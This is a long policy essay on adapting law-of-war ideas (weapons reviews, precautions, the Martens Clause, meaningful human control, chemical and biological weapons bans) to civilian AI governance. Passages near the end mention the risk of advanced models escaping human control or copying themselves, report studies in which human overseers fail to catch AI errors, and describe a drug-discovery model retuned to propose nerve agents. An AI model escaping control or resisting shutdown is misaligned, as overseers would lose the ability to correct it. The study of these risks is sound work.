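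Weapons reviewers also have a narrower task, which is to foresee a system's effects in its normal or expected use, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, states do not have to foresee every possible misuse, although new technology calls for more care. This works for a rifle, which a reviewer can approve without predicting that a soldier will shoot a prisoner, but misuse is a large part of the problem with general-purpose AI. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development among the possible misuses of civilian AI. The EU code is broader than Article 36 on this point because it tells developers to consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the other software that companies may connect to a model.

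Article 36 also places the duty to review a weapon on the state that wants to use it. The nearest civilian equivalent is a health service that checks a model before buying it. Requiring such checks might be sensible, but the rule would not apply to a developer that sells directly to the public.

The record of Article 36 is a further reason for caution. Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, almost 50 years after the protocol was adopted. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argues that national reviews alone cannot deal with autonomous weapons, because governments may read the duty narrowly and reach inconsistent results. It also objects to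 leaving the decision to the states that want the weapons. Civilian regulators could avoid the secrecy by publishing their findings, but a developer that evaluates its own model has the same conflict of interest.

Lawyers also disagree about how much military AI the duty covers. Rosen thinks that software which only supports decisions might fall outside it. Buchan includes such software when it feeds directly into targeting, such as Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected members of armed groups for human analysts to check. Buchan's reading seems better for systems that propose targets, but it still leaves out navigation software. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch between AI, a set of techniques with many military functions, and Article 36 practice, which has centred on the rules for weapons and fighting. The mismatch is greater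 when most of the functions are civilian.

Weapons review treats a modified weapon as new if the change is material, and this rule may be worth copying exactly. Under it, Buchan would require a new review when defensive software gains the ability to hack back, but not when a drone is made lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks this is unnecessary, but it may be safer for a commercial AI model that its developer updates every few weeks.

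### Feasible precautions

The duty to take precautions transfers to civilian AI more easily because most of it makes sense without an enemy. Verifying a target becomes testing a model, warning civilians becomes telling users about known faults, and calling off an attack becomes withdrawing a product. Similarly, the rule about choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets becomes a rule that if two designs give patients about the same benefit, the company must pick the one that harms fewer of them. In the invented example, this rule would require the screening step, which the converted proportionality test did not.

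Many governments take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances. An officer in battle may have minutes and poor information, but a company usually has months and may have records of millions of earlier conversations, so the company should have to do much more to meet the same standard.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. These people control a single event and can still stop it. A developer makes one decision to release a model, and millions of uses follow. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can keep checking how the model is used and suspend the service. If it publishes the weights, it has to take its precautions before release.

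*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, a Lieber Institute essay, recommends Germany's legal review of cyber tools as a useful model for military AI. Germany combines the review with operational planning and the duty to take precautions, so that lawyers consider a tool together with its intended use. Civilian AI may not need to borrow this duty from the law of war, because negligence law has long required reasonable care and due diligence already requires something similar of states. The law of war would mainly add a concrete list of steps. *Taming the Killer Robot*, by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, borrowed in the opposite direction, reviewing ethical principles for civilian AI in order to write eleven for armed forces.

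### The Martens Clause

Under the Martens Clause, an act is not allowed merely because no treaty forbids it. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". AI also develops faster than treaties do, so the clause has obvious appeal.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. An essay on the ICRC's blog (2017) describes a narrow reading, in which the clause only confirms that customary law still applies, and a broad one, in which the principles of humanity and public conscience can themselves make a practice unlawful. Human Rights Watch relies on the broad reading to argue that fully autonomous weapons would violate both principles and that states should therefore ban them in advance.

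Environmentalists have already tried to extend the Martens Clause to peacetime. In October 2000, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted *A Marten's Clause for environmental protection* (2000) by consensus, with the United States abstaining. The resolution, which is not binding, urged all UN members to accept that, until a fuller environmental code exists, custom, public conscience and the values of "humanity acting as steward for present and future generations" protect the biosphere. The UN's International Law Commission included an environmental Martens Clause in its 2022 principles, but those principles concern armed conflict, the clause's original field.

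An AI version of the Martens Clause could protect people affected by AI until governments write more specific rules. Governments would give up little by accepting it, so agreement is fairly likely. But it would fill a smaller gap than the original did. In 1899 a captured fighter without prisoner-of-war status might have had no other legal protection, whereas a patient today is protected by human rights and national law. The clause's appeal to public conscience would also be harder to invoke against a product that more than a billion people choose to use than against a weapon.

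### Reinterpreting general rules

Some lawyers think borrowing is unnecessary because general rules already cover new technology. They can cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Most of the law of war predates the atomic bomb, but the court held that the law's principles apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Russia, Britain and the United States all accepted that the law of war applied to nuclear weapons.

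The judges also rejected a form of borrowing, the argument by some states that the old bans on poison and poison gas covered nuclear weapons because radiation poisons people. The court replied that governments had always understood those bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It also noted that states had banned biological and chemical weapons through specific treaties.

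The court held that the general principles applied to nuclear weapons, but the judges could not agree on the result. They found the weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on that paragraph of the opinion, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Martens Clause did not help, because the court cited it only to confirm that the principles applied. States that wanted a ban negotiated one in 2017, and Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces that treaty partly to the gap the court had identified. The treaty took effect in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state.

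The Just Security essay that favours "evolutionary interpretation" relies on the court's reasoning, though it denies that governments should regulate AI as a weapon. It argues that an AI treaty would take years, that new technology might overtake it, and that negotiators seeking consensus might weaken standards that already bind them. The last point is serious, given what happened to labour standards in trade agreements. Reinterpretation also spares governments from having to find an equivalent of military advantage that makes sense in a hospital.

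But the essay says that it raises more questions than it answers, including whether the existing law leaves gaps. One gap is that companies, according to the essay, have only a social responsibility to respect human rights. A treaty would not necessarily close this gap. The Council of Europe's convention is technology-neutral, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private activity to limit its effect.

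General rules also set no numerical thresholds and create no inspectors. A government could accept that the right to life covers the medical model and still not know how many deaths should make it act, or who should check the company's figures. A post on Völkerrechtsblog calls the challenge of governing AI fundamentally institutional, and compares it with the challenge that led states to create the IAEA.

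Compensation is unsettled too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that work on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and has paid much less attention to who compensates the victims, especially when the harm crosses a border. If an American company trained a model, a German firm adapted it, and it gave fatal advice to a patient in Kenya, existing principles would support a claim by the patient's family in general terms. The family would still need a court with jurisdiction over one of the companies and a rule for dividing the blame between them.

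## Has human control crossed from weapons to civilian AI?

Campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as a rule for weapons, under which people, not machines, should keep real power over the use of force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Despite the similarity, the two norms may have developed separately, because European governments began limiting computer decisions about people in the 1970s, long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons.

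### What the campaigners asked for

The phrase "meaningful human control" became widely known through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the campaign group Article 36. British ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper nevertheless called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and suggested this could be entirely legal. Both statements could be true if "control" meant only that someone had set some limits on the weapon's mission, which is always the case. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude such minimal control.

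The group listed three requirements for meaningful control. The operator and planners need enough information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each attack, so a weapon that makes several attacks, each needing fresh judgement, is no longer under meaningful control. Article 36 (2015) later said that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer.

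The group argued mainly that judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive takes a moral decision, and that the law depends on people who are free to break it and choose not to. More accurate software would not answer that objection. This argument is hard to apply to civilian uses, where people often want the most accurate result and do not mind that a spam filter, for example, cannot make moral decisions.

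Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. UNIDIR noticed early on that delegates were dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", which left it unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates from Human Rights Watch and IHRC, used the phrase to define the weapons that campaigners opposed as those that would select and attack targets without such control.

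Military powers preferred other terms to "human control". American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain's position, described in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, rules out systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports that the talks produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but little else that states could agree on. By 2025 the experts' draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control".

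### A theory that also covers cars

Philosophers tried to define "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from work on free will, specifically on when a person controls an action well enough to deserve blame for it. A drug addict's action comes from the addict's own mind but may not respond to reasons in the way responsibility requires. They applied the same idea to machines and proposed two necessary conditions.

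Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It must also do so in situations that differ from the current one, so a good record is not enough. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

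The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the army is responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

This account is looser than the 2013 one because a system can be under meaningful control without anyone approving each attack, provided that people have limited its use to situations it can handle. It is also stricter, because a person who approves every attack may still have no real control. Control doesn't make an action acceptable, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime is still in control of it.

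Because the conditions don't mention enemies or targets, they can apply outside war, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use automated driving as their first example. A self-driving car should follow the reasons society has written into traffic law, even if its owner interprets them differently. Engineers can make control easier by changing the car's surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. Drivers may need new training and licences so that they can take over when the car requires it.

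The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates both conditions. An Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across the road. American crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The car therefore failed the tracking condition, and probably the tracing condition too, since the engineers who understood the software relied on a driver to catch its mistakes. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A rule that requires only a human presence can give prosecutors someone to blame without ensuring that anyone has control.

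### Did the AI Act borrow the idea?

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, education and policing. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

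Nearly every element of human control over civilian AI has a precedent in civilian law. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a more general right not to be subject to significant decisions made only by computer, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept that right. Under guidance that European privacy regulators finalised in 2018, human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The stop button comes from machinery law, which has long required emergency stops on dangerous equipment.

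Official documents also connect the weapons debate to the AI Act. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, published a statement on autonomous systems. The group, whose members included Van den Hoven, said that meaningful human control had first come up as a limit on weapons and presented it as a principle for autonomous systems in general. The Commission then asked another panel to write ethics guidelines that built on this work, and the 2019 guidelines listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said in the explanatory memorandum that the rules for high-risk systems derived from those guidelines.

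So the idea had a clear route into the act, but Article 14 would probably look much the same if the weapons debate had never happened. It does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", and lawmakers could have assembled its operative parts from privacy and product safety law. The weapons campaign probably contributed some political urgency and the principle that somebody must remain responsible. Of the layers that a transplant can carry, lawmakers borrowed the principle and attached it to rules that Europe already had.

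The act also leaves out the norm's original field, since it exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The United States has a similar gap. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes the accord that American AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which provides for internal controls, an oversight team and outside audits but does not cover autonomous weapons.

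### From authorising an attack to stopping a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act largely includes the NGO Article 36's demand for information, since it requires that overseers can understand a system and interpret its output. It mostly omits the demand for a positive action. Under the 2013 proposal a person must start any attack, whereas a high-risk civilian system may generally act until a person stops it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

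The EU AI Act shifts accountability from the human overseer to the organisation. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and any fines fall on companies. Human control also applies to a system that may make thousands of decisions a day, rather than to a single attack.

These changes make sense for most civilian uses. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan, so refusing one does not need the same safeguard as killing someone. A person who had to approve every transaction in a fraud filter would soon stop reading them. The power to stop a system works best when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice a pattern. It works badly in a car, as in Tempe, where the overseer had a few seconds to react.

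General-purpose AI fits less well. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and, for the most capable models, to assess risks, but Article 14 applies only when somebody builds or offers the model as part of a high-risk system. When a person asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck, nobody else oversees the answer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so there is little enforcement experience to learn from.

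People who use AI agents also seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and intervening, without any law requiring it. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it work without asking permission in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

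### Do overseers catch the mistakes?

Article 14 relies on a competent person with a good interface noticing when a system goes wrong. The experimental evidence is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six cases with a chatbot's advice. A randomly chosen half received sound advice throughout. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and could ignore it. They averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors with sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but these doctors had the sort of training that regulators hope will solve the problem.

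Experience makes people somewhat better at overseeing AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

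*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the Commission's own research centre on whether human oversight protects against discrimination. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. This is probably the most relevant finding for Article 14, because the participants worked in these fields and the act lists both hiring and lending as high-risk.

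Rewards and feedback don't seem to fully stop people from following an AI's wrong answers. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters secretly controlled. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

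Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who carried out some colonoscopies with AI assistance and some without. The rate at which they found precancerous growths in unassisted examinations fell from 28 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

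Experimental evidence also weakens the case for oversight as a way to catch errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, so as systems improve, a reviewer who can change their output will more often make it worse. Article 36's argument avoids this problem because it concerns responsibility rather than accuracy, but it is strongest for decisions to kill.

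The experiments do not show that oversight is useless. They mostly test one person responding to one recommendation. An organisation can do more, such as planting known errors to test its reviewers or having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy who surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight, argued in 2022 that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. That would replace a requirement to have a person present with one that an inspector could check.

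### The norm at home in Geneva

The norm of human control over weapons remains unsettled. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties decide by consensus. According to the legal news site Jurist, the United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Delegates instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

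Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. During the conference, the ICRC had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control, and it later said it regretted the outcome. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is well over the third of the world's states that Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively associate with a tipping point. But the countries that build the most advanced weapons are what they call critical states, and a rule without them would change little.

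### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the one clear statement the United States and China have made on the subject. It covers a single decision that very few people can make and that neither government wanted to hand to a machine. It included no way to check compliance, but it was precise enough that a later government would find it embarrassing to contradict.

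After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, officials described the outcome differently. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest version, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a single interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

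These are different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing one target, and the others might not. Involvement is also weaker than control, since an officer who presses a button on a computer's advice would count as involved. The Chinese account has one line on AI, which Thorbecke quotes, and it does not mention military use. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how an agreement on military AI would work.

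The Chinese wording may refer to the risk of advanced models escaping human control, rather than to weapons. The Straits Times (2026) uses "human control" in this sense in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Thorbecke notes that a Chinese policy framework published in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and that DeepSeek paid an outside body to assess whether one of its models could escape. Thorbecke adds that machines acting on their own would threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. A government can therefore sincerely want AI under human control without giving its citizens the right to have a person review a decision about them.

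### Is the vagueness useful?

Sweijs and Romansky argue that international norms spread more easily when governments can adopt, verify and enforce them. Human control is easy to adopt because it is vague enough for campaigners, the Pentagon, the European Commission and the Chinese foreign ministry to all endorse some version of it. It is hard to verify because, from outside, a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a government gains a good reputation from endorsing a norm without changing what it does.

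The vagueness has done less harm in civilian law because courts have been able to reduce it. The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve the computer's choice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Earlier that year a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's human review of some decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. Both courts asked much the same question as the campaign group Article 36 did about the officer with the button, and their answers were binding on the companies.

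No court has done this for autonomous weapons, and the arguments in Geneva have therefore not stopped the EU from making its own version binding. Those arguments matter more for a worldwide agreement on civilian AI. A government that resists the word "control" in weapons talks will probably resist it in an AI treaty too, in case the stricter meaning is later applied to its armed forces. The Council of Europe's AI convention asks parties only for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and the United States signed it on those terms in 2024. Negotiators could likely win wide support for human oversight in similar language. For that language to have any effect, they would have to specify who must be able to stop which systems and how to test whether overseers notice problems.

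## Can weapons bans serve as models for prohibitions on AI?

The Geneva talks are about one use of AI, but a broader campaign wants governments to prohibit several uses and behaviours outright. It cites treaties against weapons as evidence that they can. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

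### What the campaign asks for and what has followed

The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any particular one. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or passing off a chatbot as a human. Others would apply to the systems themselves, prohibiting anyone from deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or from developing AI that can copy itself without human authorisation or that nobody can immediately shut down.

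It lists as precedents the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, the mine ban, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning and the high seas treaty. Some are stronger precedents than others. The cloning declaration is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. The Montreal Protocol phased out industrial chemicals for which companies could find substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best precedent, because nearly every government has joined it and inspectors check compliance. They have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

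The campaign's timetable has slipped. Its organisers suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit produced only a voluntary declaration. They then looked to the UN's Global Dialogue in July, where Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists recurring themes that are mostly about access, capacity, human rights and cooperation. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

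The subject got more attention in the autumn. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries signed a call for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

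France then issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories reaffirm a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked for a risk framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). No agreement on red lines had emerged by early December, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

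A treaty can still be good if it comes late. The harder problem is wording the prohibitions, and weapons treaties offer three techniques for doing so.

### Banning a design: blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before armies had put such weapons into general use. The protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also prohibits transferring them to anyone. It exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use.

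That exemption was needed to reach agreement. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and either kind can injure an eye by accident. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind. Their position prevailed, so armies gave up those weapons but kept their other lasers.

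The preparation also took years. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross convened four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, technical and legal questions. The United States opposed the ban at first but later became one of its leading supporters.

A ban based on design purpose would suit some AI products. Governments could prohibit software designed to produce sexual images of children without affecting other image generators. Such a ban would also apply to somebody who retrains a published model specifically to attack power grids. But the developer of the original model did not specifically design it to do harm, and could truthfully call any harm incidental. The blinding laser formula would therefore exempt nearly all general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem in its list of banned practices. Its ban on manipulative AI, for example,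 covers systems that have a harmful effect as well as those with a harmful objective.

### Banning a purpose: germs and chemicals

Chemists can evade a list of banned substances by inventing one that isn't on it. The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided this problem by banning germs and toxins of types and in quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did the same two decades later. Their treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The purposes permitted under the Chemical Weapons Convention include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical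 weapons, and policing.

The criterion has worked well as a definition. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's lists, because cities need it to clean drinking water. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), could still find that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons when it dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury that year was not on the lists either. Governments did not agree to add its family, the Novichoks, until November 2019, but the attack still violated the convention. The rules for tear gas also depend on its purpose, so police may use it on a crowd but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

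Quantity matters because it is evidence of intent. A laboratory can plausibly claim to keep a few milligrams of ricin for cancer research, but not a barrel.

### Lists, declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention does list chemicals, in three schedules, but these guide inspections and do not define the ban. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Governments must declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts, along with many other large chemical plants, and inspectors visit a selection each year.

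Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse the inspection, but it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

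The chemical weapons regime itself borrowed norms from other treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA. Inspection was therefore extended from nuclear material to chemicals, and the purpose test was extended from biological agents to chemicals, which gives some support to proposals to extend both to AI. However, inspectors can weigh and locate chemicals and uranium, which is harder to do with AI models.

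### One model, a drug and a toxin

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used an AI model to propose new drugs, penalising molecules the model predicted would be toxic. For a 2021 conference on chemical weapons, the company's researchers changed the model to reward toxicity instead. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that the model then proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and new compounds the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

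The general-purpose criterion works well when applied to the people who use such a model, because it permits a chemist to look for a painkiller but not to plan an attack. The convention already prohibits developing chemical weapons or helping anyone to do so, and it requires governments to make this a crime in national law.

A ban based on purpose is hard to apply to a company whose model serves a million chemists with different purposes. If the company's own purpose counts, the model is lawful, because the company wants to sell a useful product, but if the worst user's purpose counts, every capable model is unlawful. Quantity doesn't settle the matter either. A factory that buys a thousand tonnes of an ingredient and sells nothing looks suspicious, but one copy of a model can serve both a chemist developing an Alzheimer's drug and one making a nerve agent. Their questions may even look alike,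 since some Alzheimer's drugs and nerve agents block the same enzyme.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, similarly argue that the threat depends far less on the model than on its user, the information it can access and the decisions people let it shape. A ban that binds developers therefore has to apply to what they control, namely the model's capabilities, safeguards or release.

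A ban on capabilities would treat a model like a Schedule 1 chemical once it scored above some level in tests of weapons design. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Taken literally, that would cover search engines, so negotiators would have to decide how much help to allow, and for whom. The ban would also rule out some useful models, because a model has to be able to recognise toxic molecules to screen them out of a drug programme.

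A rule on safeguards would permit the capability if the developer refused dangerous requests, checked who its users were and kept records. Companies' own safety policies mostly work like this. The campaign quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". These conditional promises resemble a licence more than a ban "under any circumstances". A conditional rule is probably better for chemistry and biology, but it makes the comparison with weapons bans much weaker.

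A ban on release would prohibit publishing the weights of models above a threshold. Outsiders could detect a breach because published weights are public. But detecting a breach would not reverse it, and countries whose companies publish their models would bear most of the burden.

### Sarin and the chip cluster

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements maintained by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. When only two states sign a treaty, they inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. For 13 years, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many parties use an institution's inspectors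 in about 47 per cent of cases, roughly ten times as often as two-party treaties do. Many governments could not easily arrange to inspect one another, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for a global AI treaty, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

They also describe where the comparison fails. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of GPUs (the chips that developers use to train AI) can produce both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. This contrast is slightly unfair, because sarin is the OPCW's easiest case. Its inspectors also visit plants that make phosgene for plastics, where the substance is expected and they have to judge whether the declared use is credible. They can at least compare how many tonnes of material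 went into the plant with how many came out, but there is no equivalent measurement for a model's knowledge.

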